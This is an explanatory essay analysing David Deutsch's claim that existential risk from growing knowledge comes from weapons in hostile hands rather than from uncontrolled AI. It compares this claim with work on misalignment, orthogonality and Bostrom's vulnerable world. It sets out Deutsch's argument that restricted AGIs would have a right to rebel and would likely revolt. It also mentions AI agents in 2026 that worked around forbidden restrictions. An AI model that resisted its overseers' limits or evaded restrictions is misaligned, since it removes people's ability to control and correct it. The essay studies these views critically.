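# Existential danger from growing knowledge: weapons in hostile hands or AI beyond control

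## The claim and its terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. For most of history, such risks came only from nature, through asteroid impacts or pandemics. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) recounts how the atomic bomb changed that in 1945. Many scholars now think that most existential risks come from human activity. Besides nuclear weapons, the paper lists climate change, biodiversity loss, biological warfare and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these dangers grew out of knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology or computing. People disagree about where the danger in growing knowledge lies. New knowledge can put stronger weapons into hostile hands, and it may also lead to artificial minds that act against human interests with no hostile person behind them.

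David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, likens the fear of rogue artificial minds to the old fear that rebellious young people will grow up to reject their culture's values. He does this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay in *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection edited by John Brockman. In a single sentence, he says that all of today's existential dangers from the growth of knowledge come from "weapons in the hands of the enemies of civilization", not from rebellious youths. He counts as weapons mentally warped teenagers and mentally warped or enslaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, a term he uses in an unusual sense), alongside "any other weapon of mass destruction". He doesn't define "enemies of civilization", though he remarks earlier in the essay that some AGIs will no doubt be among them, just as some humans are.

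### How much the sentence claims

Read literally, the sentence is about *all* existential dangers from the growth of knowledge. One real exception, whether or not it involves AI, would refute this strong version. Climate change is an obvious candidate, since it results from industrial knowledge and nobody uses it as a weapon. A defender has to answer that climate change, however harmful, does not threaten humanity's existence. Vold and Harris leave room for this answer, since they caution that not every item on their list is a straightforward existential risk.

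A weaker version of the claim is only that weapons in hostile hands are the *main* danger. Exceptions don't refute it if they are smaller or less likely, so testing it requires comparing risks. Nielsen (2025) defends a similar view in *ASI existential risk*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power such systems will confer, together with the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, and that whether a "rogue" system gets out of control is secondary. But Nielsen differs from Deutsch in objecting that people who find rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed existential risk from AI altogether.

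The word "today" matters as much as the word "all". In 2019 Deutsch thought that no AGI existed, so the part of his claim about artificial rebels was almost trivially true at that time, at least in his own vocabulary. He is less reassuring about the future than the sentence alone might suggest. In the same essay he writes that AGIs built without the capacity to choose their own path would have a moral right to rebel, and that sooner or later some of them would.

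Deutsch put the point more sharply in 2021, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen on *Conversations with Tyler* that the main worry was the enslavement of AGIs. Slaves often rebel, he said, and a rebellion of slaves potentially more powerful than their masters would end badly. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, he called a slave revolt the most plausible route to an AGI catastrophe, though he guessed that people would not make the mistake of enslaving AGIs. He also argued that it would be a crime to create an AGI without giving it the means to join society as a person, and described "enemies of civilisation" as a serious danger now.

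Extending the strong version from 2019 to the future therefore requires further argument. Anyone who attributes the extended version to Deutsch must either count the slave revolt as a case of "weapons in the hands of enemies" or concede that Deutsch himself has given an exception.

### Knowledge, persons and two senses of AGI

Part of Deutsch's disagreement with AI researchers is about words. He uses "explanatory knowledge" to mean an understanding of how and why things work, which people create by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. Genes hold knowledge that isn't explanatory. He described an experiment on Conversations with Tyler in which researchers put a squirrel on a concrete floor with some nuts. The squirrel went through its usual motions for burying them, scrabbling with its hind legs and nudging the nuts, although this had no effect. Its genes contain a procedure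 for storing food, but the squirrel has no idea what the procedure is for. Such knowledge can still be powerful. Deutsch says the genes for photosynthesis have changed the surface of the Earth more than humans have so far.

Deutsch uses "person" to mean any entity that can create explanatory knowledge. He told Nautilus that beings on other planets would qualify if they could create new explanations. A machine that could do so would also qualify, and Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean such an artificial person rather than a better version of existing AI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), a summary of a talk he gave by video link, lists the proposition that AI, considered as a computer program, is the *opposite* of AGI.

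Deutsch illustrates this with chess. Programmers have improved chess engines since the 1940s, he writes, by confining the search more and more tightly to lines of play that are likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess too, but it could also refuse to play, abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a different game. The important point for him is that the machine chooses its own aims. He has kept this view as AI systems have improved. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he maintains that human thinking consists primarily in choosing motivations. He did accept a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it, Deutsch would find this convincing.

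Most AI researchers use the term AGI differently, to mean a system that matches humans at most intellectual tasks, whether or not it picks its own aims. Vold and Harris define general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of cognitive resources on a wide range of tasks. A machine could meet that definition and still not be an AGI in Deutsch's sense. So when he said in Walker's dialogue that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon, he was not forecasting how well machines will perform.

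An exchange in that dialogue shows how much the claim depends on the definition. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why a very capable machine, programmed with goals unlike human ones, could not serve people contentedly forever. Deutsch replied that he would not call such a machine general, since creativity and obedience contradict each other. This reply does not settle whether Pinker's machine is impossible or only needs another name. It also leaves open whether there could be a machine of the kind that worries many AI researchers, one that is extremely capable and pursues a fixed goal nobody wanted. Such a machine would be neither a tool that does as its owner wishes nor a person in Deutsch's sense, so his sentence about enemies and their weapons does not obviously cover it.

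### How bad, and through what cause

Vold and Harris explain existential risk with two measures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Scope is the number of people at risk, and severity is how badly the outcome would affect them. An existential risk is at the extreme of both, threatening all or almost all future generations with death or a permanent, drastic reduction in the quality of life. A global catastrophe kills millions or more, but humanity can recover. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set the minimum for a global catastrophe higher, at roughly a tenth of the world's population, though they give the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as a historical example.

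The distinction affects what can count as evidence for Deutsch's claim. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of weapons that could cause a global catastrophe, yet according to Vold and Harris, experts assign a relatively low probability to human extinction from nuclear war. The explosions would be unlikely to kill everyone directly. Extinction, if it happened, would more probably follow over years, as land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran short. Evidence that hostile people can kill on an enormous scale therefore does not establish that they pose an existential danger. An existential catastrophe also need not involve mass death. Grey and Segerie include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and a world in which advanced AI systems have permanently taken power from humanity.

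Writers on AI usually sort the dangers by cause as well. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause, and the AI may work exactly as its designers meant it to. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend, and it can do harm even when everyone involved means well. Grey and Segerie add systemic risks, which arise from the way AI fits into economies and political institutions and which no single actor intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four headings: malicious use, competitive pressure between firms or states, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs.

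Loss of control, by contrast, refers to a state of affairs in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Misalignment can lead to that state, and so can malice, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues list the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use. In that scenario, a hostile person releases agents that then continue without him, so it can reasonably be called both malicious use and loss of control. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which also did not fit cleanly into any one category.

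### Four cases

Deutsch's phrase combines an enemy and a weapon, and it helps to ask about them separately. One question is whether a human, an AI or nobody intends the harm. The other is whether the harm comes from a weapon of mass destruction (ordinarily a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon) or from something else.

| Case | Who intends the harm? | By what means? | Does Deutsch's claim cover it? |
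|---|---|---|---|
| A cult uses AI to make a pathogen | Humans | A weapon of mass destruction | Yes |
| A misaligned AI makes a pathogen | The AI, if it can intend anything; otherwise nobody | A weapon of mass destruction | Only if a machine of this kind can be an enemy of civilization |
| Enslaved AGIs revolt | The AGIs | Such a weapon, or something else | Only if the AGIs count as weapons or as enemies |
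| Humans slowly lose influence to AI, without violence | Nobody | Something else | No |

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that the cult is a danger of the kind Deutsch describes. Hendrycks and colleagues, who take rogue AI very seriously, come close to his wording when they write that advanced AI could itself be a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists. The slow loss of influence is just as clearly not a danger of that kind, because it requires no attack and, as Grey and Segerie point out about systemic risks in general, no single AI that behaves badly. If this loss is a real existential danger, the strong version is false as a claim about the future.

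The misaligned AI is harder to classify. This case involves a weapon, possibly the same pathogen that the cult would have made, but it may not involve an enemy. If the AI is a person in Deutsch's sense, it can be an enemy of civilization like any other, and his claim covers the case. If it is a very capable system that has never chosen an aim of its own, it is hard to see how it could be an enemy on his terms. Its builders are not enemies either if they only made a mistake. There would then be a weapon of mass destruction with no enemy holding it, which the 2019 sentence does not cover.

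Deutsch's wording is ambiguous about the revolt. He lists enslaved AGIs among the weapons, which makes sense while they obey their masters, but once they revolt they are in nobody's hands. One could instead count the rebels as the enemies of civilization, but that fits poorly with his view that slaves are entitled to rebel. One could also treat the slaveholders as the enemies and the revolt as the last consequence of their crime. This is perhaps closest to the spirit of the essay, though it would class engineers as enemies even if they sincerely believed that their restrictions were safety measures.

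A single catastrophe can involve both a weapon and a rebellion, because the weapon is the means of harm and the rebellion is its cause. Much of the confusion comes from treating the two as alternatives. If an AI escaped its makers' control and released a pathogen, the event would be both a rebellion and a use of a weapon of mass destruction. Classifying it under "weapons" would not show that rebellious AI is harmless.

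How much the claim asserts therefore depends on how "enemy" and "weapon" are defined. If any agent that sets out to do mass harm is an enemy and whatever it uses is a weapon, the claim holds in the first three cases, but only because it has become nearly true by definition, and it no longer gives any information about whether artificial minds are likely to turn hostile. Only a narrower reading, in which the enemies must be human and the weapons must be under their control, is worth disputing, because it denies something that many AI researchers believe and would be refuted by a credible path to extinction through a misaligned AI.

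The four cases leave out two combinations of intent and means. In the first, a government could use AI for surveillance and censorship to make its hold on power irreversible, which Hendrycks and colleagues class as malicious use. A human intends this harm, and it need not involve a weapon of mass destruction, though Deutsch's broad use of "weapon" might cover AI used this way. In the second, also described by Hendrycks and colleagues, an accident in automated warfare escalates before anyone can intervene. People on each side hold weapons, but nobody intends the catastrophe.

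The choice of category has practical consequences. Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause to find where people can intervene. Vaccines would help against a pathogen no matter who had made it. Restricting who may use a powerful AI system would hinder the cult but do nothing about a misaligned system run by its own developers. An AI that reliably did what its user wanted would remove the danger of misalignment, but it would also help the cult.

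## Deutsch's argument that artificial minds add no new kind of danger

Deutsch's sentence about weapons and enemies rests on a longer argument about what minds are and how they create knowledge. Deutsch gives most of this argument in his 2019 essay and fills in the rest in interviews. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Any universal computer can run any computation that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. The human brain is a universal computer, so people can think whatever an AGI can think.
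2. The only differences left are in speed and memory, and people can use the same technology as AGIs to make them up.
3. Nobody can create explanatory knowledge without the freedom to revise their goals along with their other ideas. A mind locked to one goal is therefore not general, and it will fail at problems that its designers did not foresee.
4. Morality is a kind of knowledge, and it improves as people find and correct errors in it.
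5. An AGI would start with the culture of the society that made it. If that society is open to criticism and change, and brings the AGI up as a free member, the AGI has no more reason than a human child to become an enemy.

Deutsch concludes that AGIs, by which he means artificial persons, could be very dangerous, but only in the way that humans are. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), a podcast interview with Sam Harris, he called it racist to think that they are more dangerous than humans. He accepts that some AGIs will be criminals, and he expects the law to deal with them much as it deals with human criminals.

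### How far universality reaches

In the 1930s, Alan Turing worked out how a single machine, given the right program, could carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind could. Deutsch later extended the idea to physics, holding that a universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can, including a brain. He told Pinker, in a 2023 dialogue hosted by Walker, that some program must therefore exist that would make a computer an AGI. By the same reasoning, an AGI cannot go beyond what a universal machine can do, and Deutsch thinks the human brain is already capable of the same range of computations.

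This replies to Harris's worry that a superintelligence might be as far beyond people as people are beyond chickens, so that they could not follow its thoughts even if it tried to explain them. Deutsch answered that humans, unlike chickens, have the necessary memory and know how to learn a language. If an alien's explanation took up a terabyte and a brain could hold only a hundred gigabytes, people could add storage, as they have done in a cruder way since they invented writing. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the investor Naval Ravikant, he went further and said that the human way of creating knowledge is the most powerful there is.

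One objection is that no brain is universal. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program. Humans have finite memories, and nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so inborn structures may constrain human thought permanently. Some theories will not fit in a finite memory, so the limit affects which theories people can understand as well as how much they can remember. Another participant adds that people could not notice such a gap, because they could not think of the ideas they were missing.

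Deutsch has a general answer to such claims. He said in Dwarkesh Patel's 2022 interview *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes* that a theory that something is impossible must explain why, since otherwise one could call anything impossible. That seems fair, and nobody in the debate has named an idea that humans are provably unable to grasp. But he also qualified his claim that a brain can run "any" program, telling Patel that speed and memory still limit what it can run.

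That qualification matters a great deal for the question of danger. morningstar-daemon's *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, accuses Deutsch of confusing what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs, and notes that computers can be universal in Turing's sense without being equally capable. Pinker made much the same point when Deutsch remarked that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, replying that it would still be a bad choice for playing video games.

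Patel applied the objection to people. He cited a survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, unable to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, in the sense that nothing in their hardware prevents it unless they have brain damage. He said they lack knowledge, including a whole culture of logic and mathematics that they would have to learn. Patel countered with studies of identical twins who were adopted by different families but still had very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suspected that the similarity came from some factor the researchers had not controlled for.

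Assessing AI risk does not require deciding who was right about IQ. Even if every difference between minds is a difference in knowledge, a group that knows far more than its opponents, and can use what it knows sooner, may still defeat them. Many peoples lost wars to better-armed invaders whose weapons they could have learned to make, given time. Universality is a good argument that people could in principle understand an AGI, but it does not follow that they could defend themselves against one.

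### Speed, copies and the time to catch up

The argument then depends on whether humans would get the extra speed and memory soon enough. Harris asked Deutsch to imagine artificial teenagers who were no cleverer than their human parents but thought a million times faster. If their parents left them alone for a week, they would have about 20,000 years to scheme. Deutsch replied that the teenagers would do one year of thinking before they did 20,000, and that after that first year they would like to take humans along with them. People could adopt any of the teenagers' new ideas that were better than their own and argue them out of any that were worse.

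At a million times human speed, however, a year of thought takes about half a minute, which leaves people little time to talk with the machine. Deutsch answers that before anyone could build an AGI that diverged from us in minutes, someone would have built one that took years, and the same technology would have given people add-ons for their brains.

Harris then asked what would happen if superhuman AI turned out to be easier to build than a connection between a computer and a brain. People might need the superintelligence to tell them how to make the connection, and by then they might have built something whose goals differed slightly from theirs and which they could no longer control. Deutsch found this order of events somewhat implausible but accepted it for the sake of argument. He compared the machine's strange values to those our descendants will have in 20,000 years, which might horrify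 us without being worse than ours. Harris did not think the comparison worked, because the people who would have to live with the machine's values are alive today, and the machine might have a use for the atoms in their bodies.

Harris seems to me to have had the better of this exchange on one point at least.

 

Even if technology can equalize the speed and memory of people and AGIs, safety depends on when it does so, and the theory of computation doesn't determine the order in which inventions arrive. Unlike a faster computer, an implant has to work in living tissue and pass medical trials. Deutsch can reply that people don't have to wait for implants, because ordinary computers already multiply human intelligence. This is reasonable, provided that the computers people use to keep up with an AGI are trustworthy.

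An AGI could also copy itself, which no human criminal can do. In his essay for *Possible Minds*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that punishment would mean nothing to robots because a backup survives whatever happens to the original. Deutsch disagrees, arguing that a running copy needs hardware, so an AGI that copies itself has to share its possessions with the copy. Courts could fine a criminal AGI, reducing its access to physical resources. He compares an AGI that hides behind a backup to a gangster boss who sends minions to commit crimes and take the blame, and says the law already has remedies for this.

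This works well enough for one dishonest AGI in a society that can still enforce its laws. But a gangster has to find, train and pay his minions, any of whom may betray him, whereas each copy of an AGI starts with all the original's skills and intentions. Fines also work only if a court can collect them. Deutsch and Pinker agreed that an AI could not improve itself overnight, because science requires experiments that take time, but an AGI can copy itself without discovering anything new.

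### Whether a general mind can keep a fixed goal

The most important disagreement is about goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The usual example is a paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence that takes the planet apart because its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

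Much work on AI safety starts from the idea that an advanced AI can be made to do a particular thing. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes his subject as the theory of making advanced AIs that do this without destroying the world as a side effect. Deutsch thinks that a machine confined to a particular thing would not be an AGI.

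His reason draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, from whom he takes the view that knowledge grows by guesswork and criticism. Deutsch writes that Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for adjusting beliefs to new evidence, can only choose among guesses that somebody has already made and cannot produce new ones. In his view, the search for new explanations also has no predetermined objective, because objectives are themselves ideas that a thinker invents and improves along the way.

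Deutsch gave Pinker the example of nuclear power. Nobody in 1900 who wondered how to produce plenty of electricity in the year 2000 would have expected the answer to involve uranium. A machine built in 1900 that was incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. More generally, anyone who prevents a machine from considering certain ideas in order to keep it safe may also prevent it from finding the solution to a problem.

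Pinker accepted that such a machine would need unconstrained knowledge, but asked why it would also need unconstrained goals. In his sense, even a thermostat has a goal, since it works to reduce the difference between the actual temperature and a set one. He said a far more capable system could look for a new melody or a new cure, with complete freedom in its methods, without wanting to get up and walk around. Deutsch replied that a thermostat is not creative. A creative system in 1900 would have had to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy, and for that it would have needed values that it could change. Otherwise it would eventually have reached a dead end.

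This reply does not answer Pinker's question. Steam, electrochemistry and solar energy are all ways of producing electricity. A machine could switch between them, and even revise its criteria for promising research, while still aiming to produce electricity. Deutsch makes a strong case that a general mind must be free to revise its instrumental goals, but Bostrom's thesis is about final goals.

Deutsch gave Harris another argument, this one about final goals. He said that people are born with desires and aversions and begin to change them at once. Some choose celibacy, and others turn an inborn fear of heights into the pleasure of parachuting. Harris added that no man spends all his time donating to sperm banks, although doing so would benefit his genes enormously. These examples show that human minds are not tied to the goals their genes gave them. But Bostrom's thesis is about all possible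 minds, and humans are only one kind, so the examples do not rule out a capable mind that is tied to a goal.

Deutsch also offers a more practical reassurance. He argues that the more a person's creativity is forced into a "monomaniacal channel", the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. As evidence, he cites prehistory, when humans could innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly did, in his view because their cultures punished any departure from tradition. He remarks that creativity perverted in this way produced stasis rather than turning the planet into paperclips.

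The analogy is weak for two reasons. First, those cultures suppressed novelty as such, whereas a paperclip maximizer would welcome any new idea that led to more paperclips. Second, Deutsch himself writes that the people in these stagnant cultures outclassed all other large organisms and rapidly became the top predator, so even if their creativity was badly impaired by modern standards, they were still dangerous to the animals they hunted.

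Deutsch accepts that people could build a paperclip maximizer. When Harris asked whether they could do so if they were stupid enough, Deutsch answered that our culture's ways of correcting errors should prevent it, but that they are imperfect and something of the sort has happened many times before. Harris pointed out how far this is from the argument about universality. Deutsch agreed that universality is a claim about what must be so, while a good outcome with AGI is available to us only "if we play our cards right". So although the essay's step about goals reads like a consequence of what thinking is, it also depends on a prediction about how sensibly people will behave.

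### Morality as knowledge

If Deutsch is right that an AGI would revise even its deepest goals, the result could be good or bad, depending on how it revises them.

Deutsch rejects the idea that morality rests on basic values that nothing can alter. He thinks moral ideas, like scientific ones, grow out of earlier ideas as people correct errors. He told Harris that even an AGI without consciousness would have a morality, because it would have to decide what to do. It would begin with our morality and change it when it thought it could improve it. Harris objected that this assumes the designers would model the AGI on humans. Deutsch replied that they had no choice, since they have no culture other than their own.

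Some who share Deutsch's philosophy conclude that a mind that understands the world better than we do would also be morally better. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has a similar hope for different reasons. In Shapira's *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, he suggests that a superintelligence could, with high probability, converge on compassionate values even if it started out nasty.

Even if moral truths exist and an AGI could discover them, it might not act on them. A swindler may understand what honesty requires, and may even need to understand it in order to seem honest. Deutsch must therefore hold that a mind which improves its moral theories will also come to act on them. Human history gives him some support, since the abolition of slavery followed a long moral argument. But by his own account, intelligent people also held terrible moral ideas for thousands of centuries without correcting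 them.

The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen start from nearly the same premise as Deutsch but find it worrying. As Blackman presents their argument in *Existentialist Risk*, whoever creates an AGI also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject its makers' values. They infer that technologists who promise to align AGI with human values are promising the impossible. Deutsch could accept all of this, since he writes that no one can prove what an AGI will never think without running it. He differs from Tubert and Tiehen in his confidence in upbringing.

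He bases that confidence on how well open societies already do with children. He told Pinker that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society, and he thought people could do better with AGIs if they took the problem seriously. His figure would mean at most about 80 such people in a world of eight billion. But it describes separate people with separate upbringings. If a company made a million copies of an AGI with an unnoticed moral flaw, all the copies would have that flaw too.

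It also matters whose values an AGI would start from. Deutsch told Harris that the first AGIs would very likely be children of Western culture, which he called the only culture with a real tradition of criticism. If a dictatorship built the first AGI, his argument would give no reason to expect it to start with humane values.

Deutsch was still defending his position in *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, an interview released by *What The Bot with Reuben Adams* on 12 February 2026. The interviewer had found his views on AI risk puzzling and wanted to know why he believes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. More than half of the conversation is about morality, including whether the values of AGIs and humans would converge, whether moral arguments always change what people do, and whether an AGI might simply be bad at morality. One part discusses the orthogonality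 thesis and Hitler.

### The slave revolt

Deutsch considers a slave revolt the most plausible AGI catastrophe. Such a revolt follows from his premises, because an AGI that can revise its goals may reject limits on what it thinks or stop performing huge computations for its makers. As early as 2016, he warned Harris that shackling AIs would make a revolt very likely.

Deutsch wants AGIs to have full human rights and membership of human culture from the start, and told Pinker that it would be imperative to change the law, including the law on education, before they arrive. Many AI safety researchers recommend nearly the opposite: limiting what a powerful system can do until its makers can trust it. Deutsch's argument implies that these limits could cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. But if he is wrong about how free minds develop, lifting them would remove the only protection people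 had.

Deutsch is not alone in doubting that control is the right aim. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Emmett Shear of Softmax and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind debate whether the usual approach of emphasizing control and following instructions is fundamentally flawed, and whether people should instead understand AIs as entities with their own values.

Pinker saw no reason why a machine should mind being a slave, and he preferred to build AIs as tools rather than as agents or rivals. He also asked whether calling this slavery assumes that the machine can feel anything. Deutsch thought that feelings were inevitable in an AGI because, in his view, the human head contains nothing but computation. He argued that if surgeons replaced someone's neurons with silicon chips one at a time, the person would not notice. Pinker answered that an outside observer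 might not notice, but the person's experience might have faded away. He considered the question undecidable.

Whether an AGI can suffer is crucial to whether forcing it to work would be wrong, but less important to whether it would be dangerous. On Deutsch's account, rebellion requires only that the machine can form its own aims and that its masters obstruct them. He allowed in his conversation with Harris that a creative machine without consciousness would still make decisions of this kind.

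Another difficulty is that nobody would know for certain when the danger had begun. Deutsch thinks that today's systems are not persons and that nobody harms Siri by giving it humiliating tasks, but he offers no reliable test for when a system becomes a person. He rejects the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and observes that a test for disobedience would be paradoxical. He relies instead on Turing's supposition that people will know an AGI when they see one. In the meantime a developer has to guess, and a wrong guess could mean enslaving a person or freeing a machine that has none of the moral capacities that were supposed to make freedom safe.

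### Machines that are neither tools nor persons

Deutsch borrows an old acronym for the computer, TOM, or Totally Obedient Moron. An AGI would be the opposite, a DATA, or Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application. He considers the safety of ordinary AI a rather boring engineering matter, like the safety of driverless cars. But he told Pinker that talking about AGI safety researchers is like talking about starship safety researchers, because nobody knows what the technology will be.

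Some systems are hard to place in either group. A system might work on a task for days according to a plan, run into a restriction, and find a way around it even though its instructions forbid this. AI agents behaved in roughly this way in incidents in 2026. Such a system is not totally obedient, but it may never have chosen an aim of its own or created an explanation, in which case Deutsch would not call it a person.

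The Deep Dish's *AI Doom*, an essay sympathetic to Deutsch's idea of creativity, more usefully treats intelligence, agency and creativity as three nearly independent attributes. A true AGI would have all three, while today's AI, according to the essay, is intelligent but has neither agency nor creativity. One can use this scheme without accepting that judgement of today's AI. If the attributes are nearly independent, a machine could have a great deal of intelligence and agency but no creativity, and it would be neither a TOM nor a DATA.

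Deutsch has described something similar in nature. When Patel suggested that a cat which works out how to open a door must be a little creative, Deutsch disagreed and gave the example of a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest. The wolf meets a pattern of trees it has never seen before and has to find a way through that no wolf has used. He attributes this to an immensely sophisticated program in its genes, not to creativity. So by his own account an uncreative thing can pursue a goal flexibly in an unfamiliar environment, and a wolf is not an obedient tool.

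Deutsch could respond that an uncreative machine will never be very powerful. Patel tested this by asking about an AI trained on financial history and told to make a trillion dollars. Deutsch answered that the valuable part would be its owner's idea of how to search for profitable trades. Patel objected that newer systems such as AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess from almost nothing, don't just carry out their makers' ideas. Deutsch thought this possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. He said that nothing less than an AGI could have had the idea that people would want a smartphone.

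Even so, Deutsch granted that a clever machine might make a fortune by exploiting trades that others had missed. It could do this without inventing anything like the smartphone, and money can buy a good deal of power. The danger from an uncreative machine depends on how many of the obstacles in its way require a new explanation, and how many it could overcome with patient search and the knowledge that humans have already written down. Deutsch's argument does not establish the proportion.

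### Creativity and the mathematics of 2026

That proportion has become harder to guess as AI has improved. Deutsch saw no sign of AGI in 2023, and he and Siskin write in their talk summary that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Brett Hall, a podcaster who explains Deutsch's philosophy to a general audience, has defended this view in a series of videos criticising *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. He and Deutsch think AI will go on automating narrow tasks but will not become a creative person until someone makes a breakthrough in understanding how minds work.

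Deutsch and Pinker had already disagreed about what should count as creative. Pinker thought a ChatGPT poem about electrons, which Deutsch had reproduced on his website, was pretty creative. Deutsch did not, and said that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

A stronger example came from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Shapira hosts the show *Doom Debates*, where he has debated Hall. He lists the announcement among the links for an episode in which a guest from the YouTube channel Asian Dad Energy maintained that AI can't produce novel innovations.

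The result is hard to reconcile with the guest's claim. The model could not have copied the disproof from its training data if nobody had found one before. The disproof is also not much like an unfamiliar number produced by a calculator, because it settled a question that mathematicians cared about and had failed to answer for some 80 years.

The disproof of Erdős's famous conjecture is weaker evidence against Deutsch. The model was given the question, and mathematics has a fixed standard of success, since a proof is either valid or not. The task resembles chess in both respects, and Deutsch has always thought a machine could master chess without being a person. To pass the test he accepted from Sam Altman, a model would also have to explain why it chose its problem. The disproof does not show that a model can find a problem interesting, or decide to drop it for a better one.

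But a machine can be dangerous without choosing its own problems. The orthogonality thesis requires a machine that keeps its goal and finds ways of reaching it that its makers did not foresee. Deutsch expects a mind with a fixed goal to be bad at finding such ways. In the unit distance result, however, an AI with a set goal succeeded where human experts had been stuck. The result comes from mathematics, where the machine needs no laboratory and others can check its answer, so we cannot assume that the same methods would work as well in politics or war. Still, anyone who relies on the weakness of single-minded machines now has to explain why that weakness should persist outside mathematics.

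## The argument that growing knowledge arms small groups

Deutsch thinks the danger from growing knowledge lies in weapons and in the people who would use them. Many others agree, though some are far more pessimistic. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. One of his main fears was that biological weapons would become so easy to make that nobody could keep them from terrorist groups, or even from a single malevolent person. He also feared accidents, such as the escape of an engineered microbe from a laboratory.

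The general argument dates back at least to John von Neumann's 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes at length. Von Neumann, a mathematician, thought that the danger was intrinsic to technological power rather than to any one perverse invention, and that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Nielsen adds that each advance in understanding gives ordinary people and small groups more capacity to change the world, for good and ill. A lone killer today may murder dozens of people, which is terrible but no threat to humanity, and Nielsen asks whether technology will keep raising that number until it has "democratized" Armageddon.

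### Black balls and recipes for ruin

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

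Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, and others would have worked it out anyway. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, while governments seize glass and batteries and execute people on the spot for possessing them.

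Bostrom generalises this into the vulnerable world hypothesis: if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly that of today's world, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

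Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That is a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, so the hypothesis could be true even if no weapon could ever wipe out humanity. Bostrom thinks it unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is true.

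He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so, for example because whoever strikes first will survive.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating.
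- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology has a hidden danger, and its users cause a disaster by accident. (A strangelet is a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into a different kind.)

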